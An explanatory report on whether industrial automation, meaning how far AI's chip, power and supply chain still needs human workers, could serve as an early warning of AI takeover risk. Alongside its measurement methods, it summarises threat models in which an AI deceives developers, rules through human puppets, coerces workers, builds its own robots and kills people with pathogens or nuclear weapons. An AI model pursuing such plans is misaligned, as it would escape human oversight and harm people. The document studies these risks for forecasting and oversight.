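# Industrial automation as a leading indicator of AI takeover risk

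## Why AI's dependence on human workers matters for takeover risk

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. People who assess how near one might be usually look at how capable the models are and whether anyone can still supervise and correct them. A smaller group of researchers looks at the physical industry that AI depends on. AI systems run on chips, the chips need electricity, and people mine the ore, run the power plants and replace the broken pumps. If an AI could not keep running without these workers, the amount of work they still do might show how exposed humanity is to a takeover. Industrial automation, which reduces that amount, might serve as an early warning. As of late 2026, there is no established index of AI's dependence on human workers, only an argument for one, some proposals, and scattered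 measurements from the industries it would have to cover.

A takeover need not kill anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from two other permanent outcomes. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the ability to restore a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, they may live on, even comfortably, but with no meaningful influence over civilization's direction and no realistic way to regain it. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts an intermediate outcome, in which a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. The argument from dependence is strongest against the killing of every human and much weaker against outcomes in which an AI keeps the workers it needs.

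### The dependence argument

The argument starts from AI's dependence on physical infrastructure. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the most capable systems rely on expensive chips from one dominant supplier. Another dominant company makes those chips in factories (fabs) that need equipment from still other firms, and the finished chips sit in large data centers that need a lot of power and cooling. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds ASML's lithography machines for printing circuit patterns, TSMC's manufacturing and packaging, and specialized memory from a few Korean and US firms. No company or country controls the whole supply chain. This premise would weaken if capable AI came to need far fewer resources, because its physical dependence would then fall toward that of ordinary software.

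Hardware also wears out. In a post on whether an AI that killed everyone would doom itself, the research group AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing, lasts about five to seven years. The power grid also has many parts that break, and someone has to make the replacements. If the GPU estimate is right, most chips would be gone within a decade without new supply, and the electricity would probably fail well before that.

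Machines still depend on people for upkeep. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that removing the humans from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. Farms have far more machinery than they had a thousand years ago, but their combine harvesters would stand idle without farm workers. Much of the knowledge workers use is also unwritten. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the technology writer Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs.

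An AI that killed the people who sustain it would destroy itself too, which AI Impacts calls a form of murder-suicide. AI Impacts notes that this argument also assumes the AI has long-term goals that it must survive to achieve. Without such goals the argument fails, but so does much of the usual case for expecting an AI to seize resources and kill people. Dependence on humans also deters an AI only if it judges that dependence correctly. An AI that overestimated its ability to run a chip factory could still kill everyone, even if it later broke down.

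The AI Impacts post and a similar one by Alexey Turchin both respond to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has pictured a superintelligent AI killing everybody at once and without warning. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin observes that this scenario relies heavily on nanotechnology, meaning microscopic robots that copy themselves. Such robots would give the AI an industrial base that is quick to build, easy to hide and free of human workers. He then considers a world where neither nanotechnology nor extreme superintelligence is possible. In his scenario, the AI takes power in one country behind human puppets, builds robots there that build more robots, and only then attacks everyone else with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. He guesses that the building stage might take around a year, with chip fabs the main difficulty,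 and he thinks the AI would be most vulnerable to outside attack during it. Turchin concludes that any AI that means to rule a world without humans needs infrastructure that runs without them. He allows that an AI without robots could still kill everyone and itself, or rule over living people.

One objection is that a sufficiently capable AI would work out how to run the supply chain alone. AI Impacts grants that it might, but answers that the AI could not be confident of this without testing its skills, and that people would notice such tests much more easily than a hidden motive. It is a good deal easier to tell whether an AI is manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own grid than whether it is deceiving its developers. This argument already contains the reason for using industrial automation as an indicator, since dependence on human workers leaves physical traces and intentions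 may leave none. One reader commented under the post that it overstates the AI's difficulties, because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial remedies.

Another weakness of the reply is that it assumes preparations for independence would look unusual. Cotra expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to race to automate themselves as soon as they can, because automated production is faster and cheaper. If so, a rehearsal for running a fab without people would look like an ordinary production run. Observers could still count how many people the fab needs, but they could not treat the robots as evidence of a plot.

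### RAND's extinction study

The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, identified a similar requirement using a different method in its May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. According to The Sociable's summary, the report found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. The lead author, Michael Vermeer (2025), explained the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, and considered whether an AI could cause this, but not whether it would try.

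They considered whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Disease was harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably be almost completely lethal, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary carbon dioxide warming would not cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would, which is less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year.

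From these cases the team drew four requirements, and judged that an attempt at extinction would fail if any one were missing:

- The AI would have to acquire the objective of causing extinction.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapon launchers or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
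- It would have to carry on without humans to support it.

Industrial automation is most relevant to the last of these, which Vermeer and AI Impacts include for different reasons. AI Impacts is concerned with how the AI would survive afterwards. Vermeer points out that the AI would still have to kill the last survivors after society began to collapse, so it must keep working at least until then. A system with a stock of spare chips and a few years of automated power might meet that condition and still break down later. The amount of automation the lethal scenario requires therefore depends on whether the AI has goals beyond the killing. An indicator based only on permanent independence could suggest low risk in a case that RAND's team would consider dangerous.

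### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026, Planned Obsolescence) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the physical infrastructure that supports them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industries that produce and power them, and the robots that build and maintain those industries. This report uses the term "AI production chain" for everything needed to make and run AI systems, from mines to data centers and the transport between them.

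To meet her definition, the AIs would have to keep themselves running by repairing and eventually replacing their own power supply, buildings and chips. They would also have to multiply. At first they could do this by making their software more efficient and fitting more copies onto existing hardware, but eventually they would have to quarry high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct the buildings and power plants to run them. To keep growing, they would have to find substitutes for whatever ran short, which would take new science.

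Cotra would not straightforwardly count an AI population as self-sufficient if it could run power plants but people still ran them, because after a sudden loss of all humans it might not build robots fast enough to save the grid. She considers it an advantage that this forecasting target depends on what AI actually does as well as what it can do. This also ties the milestone to industrial data on who and what is at work in plants. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which considers machine industry in space, describes the dependence as "neither binary nor permanent" and predicts that it will decline as machines take over more of the supply chain. Because the decline would be gradual, people can track it.

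The milestone's relevance to takeover in general is less settled. Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety research, cites Cotra for the view that self-sufficiency is a prerequisite for any durable takeover. Her essay makes the narrower claim that AIs would need self-sufficiency before killing everyone. She thinks it plausible that they could take over and keep robust control while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

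Dependence may still matter in the non-lethal cases, because people who do necessary work can refuse to do it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to show how far this protection goes. Suppose an AI that cares nothing for people can share one unit of resources with them. If it keeps everything, people stop working and it produces at only a fraction θ of its full productivity. If it leaves them a share x, enough to sustain their work, it stays fully productive with the remaining 1 − x. The AI does better by sharing only when 1 − x is greater than θ. Let m be the smallest share that both keeps people working and leaves them as well off as before AI. Exchange can protect them only while θ is less than 1 − m. With an illustrative m of 0.2, the protection would end once the AI could produce 80% of its full output without people, well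 before it was fully self-sufficient.

That condition does not depend on how capable the AI is. A far more productive AI that still needed people just as much would have the same reason to share, which is a good reason to measure dependence separately from intelligence. But Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, and names robots that can run the computing supply chain without people as one development that would end the dependence. In the model, people also have a second source of leverage in the damage they could do to the AI if bargaining failed, which a count of workers would not measure.

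### What a leading indicator has to do

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes early enough before an event to allow a response. Building permits are a familiar example. Builders in most of the United States need a permit before starting a house, so a rise in permits points to construction that has not yet begun. According to NAHB's *Housing Starts and Building Permits*, builders start nearly half of single-family homes in the same month as the permit and more than 90% within two months. This short lead still gives a lumber supplier enough time to order stock.

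A leading indicator must change early enough to leave time for a response. It must also be observable, as building permits are, because local offices issue them and the Census Bureau surveys those offices every month. Finally, it must be reliable, but even permits are only roughly so, because builders abandon some projects and redesign others. The Census Bureau's *New Residential Construction Data Relationships between Permits, Starts, and Completions* shows that in 2022 total housing starts were 6.8% below permits, and starts for apartment buildings and other multifamily housing were 20.6% below.

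Indicators of rarer events are less reliable. In December 2022, *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (Ozyildirim 2022) reported that the Conference Board's index, which combines ten measures of the US economy, pointed to a recession beginning around the turn of the year. No recession had begun by early 2024, when the Conference Board withdrew the forecast (The Capital Spectator, *The US Leading Economic Index Takes One For The Team*). Economists could at least test that index against past recessions, but no AI takeover has happened, so we can judge an indicator of takeover risk only by the reasoning that links it to that risk.

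Cotra has made the clearest proposal for such a number. In her conversation with Lee, she asks for a detailed map of the AI production chain that shows what people and machines do at each stage. She wants to use the map to learn how many people the present AI population needs, and how many could die today without affecting it. We can call the number needed the required workforce, meaning the fewest people who could keep the chain running. Cotra wants to "track how it shrinks," and guesses that it now stands in the tens of millions. Lee doubts that it could fall to mere thousands, even with millions of robots at work, because the remaining tasks are spread across the world, and if the chain needs a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

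Cotra thinks declines in the number of human workers an AI needs may be more useful for policymakers to track than full self-sufficiency, which she expects to come late. Once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people rather than a million, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough to keep the machines running.

A fall in AI's measured dependence on human workers would not necessarily mean that catastrophe had become more likely. If extinction by AI requires all four of RAND's conditions, its probability can be no higher than the probability that AI meets the last one, which is being able to carry on without people. While AI plainly cannot do this, that upper limit is low, and the measure is evidence against extinction by AI in the near term. Once AI can, the limit is close to 100% and gives almost no information about the actual risk, which then depends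 on the AI's goals, what it controls and whether people can stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise insist that each step in any account of catastrophe needs its own evidence. Mohseni cites an argument that independence could even reduce the risk, because an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them.

When a mining company replaces its truck drivers with software to move ore more cheaply, it reduces the number of human workers required but may not change the chance that an AI will turn against people. Automation differs in this way from building permits, which predict houses well largely because the people who apply for them intend to build.

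## Choosing what to measure

Most automation statistics measure how much machines add to human work. The dependence argument concerns how much output would remain if the people were gone. The two can differ widely, as they do in farming. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, guesses that crop yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers kept working but gave up their machines. Without people, output would still fall by 100%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, so each makes the other more productive.

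### Common automation statistics

Farming already shows that output per worker can rise while production still depends on people. Suppose new machines let 100 people in a factory make what 1,000 made before. Output per worker rises tenfold, but the factory still makes nothing if all 100 stay home. The statistic is still somewhat useful, because the fall from 1,000 workers to 100 is the kind of change Cotra wants to track. But if economists measure output in money without adjusting for prices, a chip shortage that doubled the price of a wafer could double measured output per worker in a fab that had installed nothing new.

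Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The newest figures, for 2025, appear in Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*. The world average is 152, and South Korea leads with 1,066, or about one robot for every nine employees. These numbers depend heavily on the employment data. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) placed China third in the world, with a density of 470 in 2023. The federation's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* placed it 22nd, with 166 in 2024. China fell in the ranking because the federation had switched to updated employment figures from the country's statistics bureau. It still had about 2 million robots and had installed 295,000 in 2024 alone. On the new figures, density rose 17% that year, which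 implies about 142 for 2023, less than a third of the number first published.

The robot count is also an estimate. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) explains that, outside Japan, the federation adds up 12 years of installations and assumes that every robot works for exactly that long. A cheap robot that broke after four years would stay in the count for another eight. The count covers only manipulators (jointed or sliding arms) that move along at least three axes. It includes the robots that handle wafers in chip factories, but excludes automated storage systems and puts mobile robots in a separate category. A driverless mine truck would not count either, because it is not a manipulator. Even a perfect count would not show whether the robots could work without the employees.

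Labor's share of costs does not measure how much a chip fab depends on its staff. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) puts labor at less than 2% of the cost of processing a wafer and equipment at well over two-thirds. This is why TSMC pays less than 10% more to process a wafer in Arizona than in Taiwan, even though labor costs differ by roughly 200%. The 2% figure is useful to a company choosing where to build, but it does not follow that a fab without staff would lose only 2% of its output.

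Economists have studied a similar mistake about whole industries. Hulten's theorem, from 1978, concerns an efficient economy in which one producer's productivity changes slightly. The effect on the economy's total productivity (TFP) is that change multiplied by the producer's sales as a share of GDP:

d log TFP = Σ λᵢ d log Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i and λᵢ is its sales divided by GDP. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) shows that the formula is only an approximation and can fail badly for large shocks. Walmart and electricity production each had sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, but a large loss of electricity would do far more damage than a similar loss of Walmart. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, the paper's correction raises the estimated loss from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

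Baqaee and Farhi's result is about sectors, but the same reasoning applies to a fab's workers. Two fabs where labor is 2% of costs could respond very differently to losing 99% of their staff. In the first, machines substitute for people fairly easily, and output is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power 0.02 (a Cobb-Douglas production function). Its output would fall by about 9%. In the second, every machine needs a fixed crew, so output would fall by 99%. Before the loss, the two fabs' accounts would look identical. Studies that Baqaee and Farhi cite find that over short periods businesses are poor at substituting between labor and the goods they buy from other firms, so the second fab is more realistic.

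The share of tasks automated is closer to the right measure, but it can approach 100% while output without people stays at zero. In Cotra and Lee, Lee describes factory robots that do 90% of a task while a person sets a box of parts next to them. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire someone for the rest, and then expand production. If a plant with 1,000 workers automated 98% of the labor needed for each product and then made 50 times as many products, it would still need 1,000 workers.

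### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's three thresholds are based on what would happen to a sector without its people. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 chips a day with people and AI systems working together. It would lose a share h of its output without the people, and a share m without the AI.

- The plant reaches adequacy when h first drops below 100%. If it could make 10 chips a day by itself, it would lose 99% of its output and still qualify.
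- It reaches parity when m first exceeds h. This would be true if it made 400 chips without people and 300 without AI, for losses of 60% and 70%.
- It reaches supremacy when h drops below zero, for example if it made 1,050 chips once the people had left. Cotra's comparison is chess, where a human partner now adds nothing to a computer's play.

She had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point at which a company could fire its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. In the imaginary plant, that means making more than 750 chips a day without people, which is somewhat beyond parity.

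Parity needs a careful definition in heavily mechanized industries. A fab without machines makes no chips, so if m covered all equipment, it would already be 100%. The fab would then reach parity at the same time as adequacy. Cotra's wording avoids this by comparing the people with the AIs, but anyone measuring parity must then decide which equipment counts as AI.

Adequacy is the threshold most relevant to whether AI could survive without people, but it is very hard to observe. Someone would have to send all the workers home and wait to see whether production continued. No owner would do this to a plant if its output would drop from 1,000 chips to 10. Similarly, Cotra says nobody would bother to hand AI research to AIs that could barely do it. She doubted that AI agents had reached adequacy in research, because she expected them to get stuck within weeks, but she would not have been totally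 shocked to learn that they had. Tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might push the field forward a little over several years, so a one-month trial could not settle the question.

Supremacy should be much easier to see, since owners would make more money without the workers, but it comes far too late to serve as a warning. Cotra thinks AI systems with supremacy over the whole AI production chain would be well past bare self-sufficiency and could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

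### Measuring dependence while people are still at work

A practical measure therefore has to use quantities that someone can record before the people leave. The most direct is the required workforce, the minimum number of people needed to sustain a stated level of output. This differs from the number of employees because a payroll includes people who make production faster or cheaper but whom the plant could do without, and it leaves out the contractors who repair the equipment. Estimating the minimum means working through the production chain task by task. The level of output has to be stated because a smaller AI population would need fewer people. The estimate may become least certain when it matters most. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which a few people still do scattered jobs and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

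Unattended running time is easier to test at a single site. It is how long a facility keeps producing after the last person leaves and remote human help ends. Remote help is easy to overlook. Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, but *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo says they advise the vehicles and do not drive them, but a test of unattended running time would still have to take them off duty. The tester also has to specify which deliveries continue. With the same machines, a power plant with a month's fuel in its yard might run for a month if the fuel trains stop and much longer if they keep coming.

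Human interventions per unit of output measure how much help a system gets during normal operation. Waymo's count of 70 assistants does not show how often its vehicles need them. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained that driverless-vehicle companies had disclosed little about this, except where a few state laws required it. The senator wrote to seven companies asking for, among other things, the number of remote sessions per vehicle-mile or per trip, and how many of these changed what the vehicle did. His office published its findings in March and described "a stunning lack of transparency" about remote assistance.

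From such a rate, we can estimate how long a fleet would last unattended. Suppose a driverless truck gets stuck on one trip in 1,000 and stays stuck until a person helps. If help ended and the failures were independent, the share of trucks still moving after n trips would be 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37% after 1,000 trips and less than 1% after 5,000. At ten trips per truck per day, the fleet would be almost entirely stuck within a year and a half. This assumes that every intervention is necessary. Many may only save time, so the log has to show whether each truck would have stayed stuck without help.

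What counts as an intervention also matters. California used to rely on reports of disengagements, in which a vehicle's self-driving system switches off. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, stakeholders wanted to replace these with a narrower measure of system failures, because companies would otherwise report many routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety. The narrower measure is reasonable for a safety regulator, but measuring how much vehicles depend on people requires counting routine requests for help too. Switching to the narrower measure would lower the reading even if the vehicles needed as much help as before.

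Another candidate is the share of repairs that machines do. Lee suspects that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks and still need people because machines break. Robots break too, and he points out that a robot whose elbow motor wore out every week would not be economically viable. Counting all repairs equally would be misleading. If robots did 950 of a plant's 1,000 yearly repairs, all filter changes, and technicians did the 50 that involved pumps and lasers, the machines' share would be 95%, but without the technicians the first broken pump could still stop the plant. It would be better to weight each repair by the output the plant would lose without it, and to include repairs to the repair robots.

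The last candidate is how much skill the remaining people need. Cotra asks whether they must be specialists or could be anyone following an AI's instructions, and imagines a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, and hopes that people would refuse, but he agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. If so, this measure would change long before the others. It could also change without any new robots, because only the AI's knowledge of the work has to improve.

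How quickly the need for skilled workers changes depends largely on unwritten knowledge. Lee describes fab workers in Taiwan who know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Whether AI can learn it matters for takeover risk because specialists are hard to replace and can refuse to work, while an AI that can use untrained people only needs to find or coerce enough of them. Needing 100,000 engineers therefore gives much more protection than needing 100,000 untrained helpers, so the head count should always be broken down by skill.

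### Running, replacing and growing

All these measures also depend on what the machines are supposed to keep doing, and for how long. The chain might need far fewer people to run for a week than for ten years.

Keeping existing systems running requires operating the power plants, the grid and the cooling, and fixing what breaks in the data centers. The fabs could stand empty for the first few months without reducing installed computing power. Replacing worn-out systems also requires the fabs, their suppliers and the mines. If chips last five to seven years, as AI Impacts estimates, keeping the AI population constant would mean replacing between a seventh and a fifth of them every year. Growth also requires construction crews, new power sources and, in the long run, research into substitutes for scarce materials. Cotra adds that an AI civilization might have to protect itself against rare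 hazards such as geomagnetic storms, which a short trial would almost certainly miss.

A data center that ran for a year without staff would therefore be evidence only about running, not about replacing equipment or growing. Which of the three matters depends on the scenario. Cotra's self-sufficient AI has to be able to grow, but the AI in RAND's extinction study only has to keep running until the last survivors are dead. To illustrate with invented numbers, the chain might need 200,000 people to keep running, 5 million to replace its equipment and 8 million to grow. Someone who saw only the 8 million figure would badly overestimate how much AI's dependence on people protects them in the first few years.

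### What machines could do and what companies have installed

Cotra's milestone counts what is in place, because robots that can replace a transformer in a demonstration can't keep a grid running unless there are enough of them at the substations. She allows, however, that an AI without enough robots might find a creative solution.

She is comfortable with this choice partly because she doubts that, once the technology is capable enough, obstacles would delay its widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry faces few consumer regulations and likes new technology, and AI companies could take over the parts of the supply chain that automate too slowly. Someone who expects a much longer delay has a real disagreement with her about the future of AI, and she wants a milestone that reveals such disagreements.

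Lee's reporting gives some reason to expect a longer delay. Six years before their conversation, he visited a university where Starship's robots were delivering lunches along the sidewalks, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. This is weak evidence about fabs, because lunch delivery has thin margins and demand for AI chips is enormous, but it is still a good reason to record demonstrated abilities and installed machines separately. Installed machines show how exposed people are now. Demonstrations could warn of a change a couple of years before it reaches the plants if Cotra is right, and earlier if Lee is.

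### The measures compared

| Measure | What it shows | Data needed | How it can be gamed or misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | How much people produce with their machines | Output and employment | Can rise with prices; can be very high when output without people is zero |
| Robot density | Industrial robots relative to manufacturing jobs | Robot installations and employment | Revised job data can change it threefold; omits driverless trucks |
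| Labor's share of costs | How much of a plant's spending goes to staff | Company accounts | Outsourcing repairs turns wages into purchased services; a small share can look like a small need |
| Share of tasks automated | How much of the listed work machines do | A task list for every job | Splitting automated tasks into smaller ones raises the share |
| Required workforce | How many people the chain cannot do without | Staffing by task, including contractors, at a stated output | Leaving out suppliers lowers it; counting whole payrolls raises it |
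| Unattended running time | How long a site produces without any human help | Trials without staff; records of fuel and spare parts | Stockpiles lengthen it; remote helpers may still be on duty |
| Interventions per unit of output | How often normal operation needs a person | Logs of all human help, plus output | A narrower definition lowers it; a low rate can hide stoppages that only people can end |
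| Share of repairs done by machines | Whether machines can maintain other machines | Maintenance logs, with the output at stake in each repair | Many easy repairs can hide a few essential ones |
| Skill needed of the remaining people | How easily an AI could replace or coerce its workers | Trials in which untrained people follow AI instructions | Testers can pick easy tasks or let experts help |

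## Counting the people behind AI's supply chain

Estimating the required workforce means deciding whose work belongs to the AI production chain, counting those people and their suppliers, and then working out how many of them the chain could lose without stopping. Economic statistics are good enough for a rough count but much less useful for determining who is dispensable.

### Drawing the boundary

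A count of the people behind AI's supply chain starts with chip factories, data centers, and the power plants and grids that supply them. Chip factories need lithography machines, chemicals, gases and silicon wafers. Data centers need transformers, cooling equipment and fiber-optic cable, and power plants need fuel and spare parts. The chain extends back to mines, refineries and steelworks, and ships, trains and trucks move goods between them. All of these have suppliers too, and within a few steps the list includes companies that make work boots and accounting software.

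Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, objected that she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy, and that companies may have less reason to automate production of the many components further up the chain. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots, which can do many physical tasks without being rebuilt or reprogrammed for each, would probably take over much of this work. She expects something like what happened with language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Her answer may be right about how automation will happen, but it leaves open which people to count as part of AI's supply chain today.

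The hardest people to count are those whose work supports both AI and the rest of the economy. Suppose a truck driver spends half the week delivering chemicals to a fab and the other half delivering cereal to shops. If we want to know how much labor AI uses, we should count half a worker. But the fab can't get its chemicals without a driver, so if we want to know how many people must be alive to keep it running, we should count one whole person, unless another driver has time to make the deliveries.

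The count of electricity workers behind AI can change a hundredfold depending on whether it includes only AI's proportional share or everyone who keeps the grids running. The IEA's *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025) puts the world's energy workforce at 76 million in 2024. According to Power Peak Digest, the report assigns 22.6 million of them to generating, transmitting, distributing and storing electricity. If AI used 1% of the world's electricity, its proportional share would be 226,000 of these workers. The required workforce is somewhere between 226,000 and 22.6 million, because 1% of the staff could not maintain the power lines AI shares with other users, but an AI that wanted to survive would not need to keep every country's grid running.

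The full 76 million would be a poor substitute for either number. The IEA usefully includes people who mine lithium, copper, cobalt and nickel, but it also includes people who build cars and make buildings more energy-efficient.

The workers also need other people. Fab technicians need farmers and doctors, even though an AI does not, and if the chain has to last for decades, someone must raise and teach the next technicians. As long as the chain needs any human workers, a count that leaves out the people who support them is too low, but counting them all would include most of the economy. It seems best to report them separately, so that readers can see how much of the total depends on whether they are included.

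### Input-output tables

Economists have a standard way to trace suppliers without having to decide where to stop. Wassily Leontief developed it in the 1930s, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains it plainly. Statisticians ask every business what it buys and from whom, then add up the answers by industry. The survey takes place every five years and the tables take years to build, so the most recent detailed US tables, which cover 402 industries, are for 2017. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses the modern tables to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow, but they can also show how many people's work goes into a given product.

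Every industry's output goes either to other industries or to final users, so x = Ax + f. Solving for x gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

and the number of workers is

workers = l · x

The symbols have these meanings:

- f is final demand, a list of how much of each product goes to its final users. Here it is whatever the AI population needs.
- A is the table of input coefficients. The entry aᵢⱼ is the amount of product i that industry j uses up in making one unit of its own product.
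- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- (I − A)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse. As the OECD (2025) defines it, each entry gives the direct and indirect inputs from one industry behind a unit of final demand for another's product.
- x is the total output of each industry.
- l lists the workers each industry employs per unit of output. The dot means that we multiply each industry's output by its entry in l and add up the results.

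An invented economy has only two industries, chips and electricity. Making a unit of chips takes 0.2 units of electricity and 2 workers. Making a unit of electricity takes 0.05 units of chips and 5 workers. Final demand is 100 units of chips.

Supplying 100 units of chips takes about 303 workers, including the 200 at the chip plant who make those 100 units. Making the chips takes 20 units of electricity, and generating that electricity uses up 1 more unit of chips. Making that extra unit takes another 0.2 units of electricity, and so on. Each round is a hundredth the size of the one before, so the additions soon become negligible. Chip output is 100 + 0.05 × electricity output, and electricity output is 0.2 × chip output. Chip output is therefore 100 / (1 − 0.01), or about 101 units, and electricity output is about 20.2 units. At those levels, the chip plant employs 202 people and the power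 company 101.

Now suppose the chip company automates its plant completely. The power company still needs as many people as before, and the chip plant would stop if they all left. The input-output count includes these workers, so it falls from 303 to 101. The direct count leaves them out and falls from 200 to zero, which makes the plant look fully independent of human workers.

This calculation leaves out an important group of suppliers, the makers of long-lasting equipment. The table A covers goods that an industry uses up in production, such as electricity and chemicals. A lithography machine lasts for years, so national accounts treat it as an investment, and the people who built it do not appear among the fab's suppliers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* (2019) points out this weakness in the official US employment tables and makes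 a rough correction. It uses the share of each industry's income that goes to owners of capital to estimate how much plant and equipment the industry wears out. It then assumes that 40% of the replacement spending goes to construction and 60% to machinery, and adds the jobs involved. In the invented economy, if each unit of chips wore out 0.1 units of machinery, and each unit of machinery took 4 workers to build, the correction would add about 40 people, not counting the machine makers' own suppliers.

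### A rough estimate for 2026

The US government publishes tables with most of this arithmetic already done. Each column of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* shows the jobs across all industries behind $1 million of one industry's main product. Unfortunately, the Bureau removed the tables in February 2026 because of an error in the data they came from, and promised corrected ones with its next employment projections. The Economic Policy Institute calculated its figures from an earlier edition. The ones most relevant to AI come from its *Employment multipliers per $1 million in final demand, all private-sector industries*:

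| Industry | Direct jobs per $1 million | Supplier jobs per $1 million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 2.96 | 2.75 | 5.71 |
| Computers and related equipment | 4.37 | 2.46 | 6.83 |
| Electric power | 1.06 | 4.23 | 5.29 |
| Data processing and hosting | 1.92 | 6.46 | 8.38 |
| Construction | 5.45 | 4.80 | 10.25 |
| Metal ore mining | 1.17 | 3.73 | 4.90 |

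About 80% of the jobs behind a power company's sales are at its suppliers, so counting only its own staff would miss most of them. For chipmakers, the share is just under half.

For final demand, we can use the largest technology companies' spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the guidance that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave in October and gets $720–740 billion of capital spending for the year. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, describes this spending as a build-out of AI infrastructure and puts it at nearly three times its level two years earlier.

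The estimate below is only an illustration. It treats all $730 billion as spending on AI and assumes that 60% buys computing equipment and 40% pays for construction. It also assumes that AI data centers use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity a year at $80 per megawatt-hour, which comes to $32 billion.

| Step | Calculation | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $438 billion at 6.83 jobs per $1 million | 3.0 million |
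| Construction | $292 billion at 10.25 jobs per $1 million | 3.0 million |
| Electricity | $32 billion at 5.29 jobs per $1 million | 0.2 million |
| Starting total | | 6.2 million |
| Low case: a dollar now pays for half as much work | Starting total ÷ 2 | 3.1 million |
| High case: other buyers need as much again, and the average worker in the chain produces half as much as an American one | Starting total × 4 | 25 million |
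| High case, plus jobs that depend on the workers' own spending | 9.6 million × 4 | 38 million |

The low case allows for increases in prices and productivity since the Institute's calculations, and for the profits on AI chips. When a buyer pays far more for a chip than it cost to make, the difference creates no extra work in the fab.

The high case allows for AI spending by other companies and governments, and for the many suppliers outside the United States. The electricity figures offer a rough check on the second adjustment. The world employs 22.6 million electricity workers and generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours a year, or about 730 workers per terawatt-hour. At that rate, 400 terawatt-hours would need about 290,000 people, 1.7 times the 170,000 that the US figures imply. The two counts cover somewhat different jobs, but the comparison suggests that doubling the American figure is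 not unreasonable.

The last row adds the jobs that exist because workers spend their wages and pay taxes, such as those of grocers, doctors and public employees. The Institute's figures for these jobs would raise the starting total from 6.2 million to 9.6 million. But those figures reflect what American workers buy rather than what they need to stay alive, so they are a poor estimate of how many people the workers themselves depend on.

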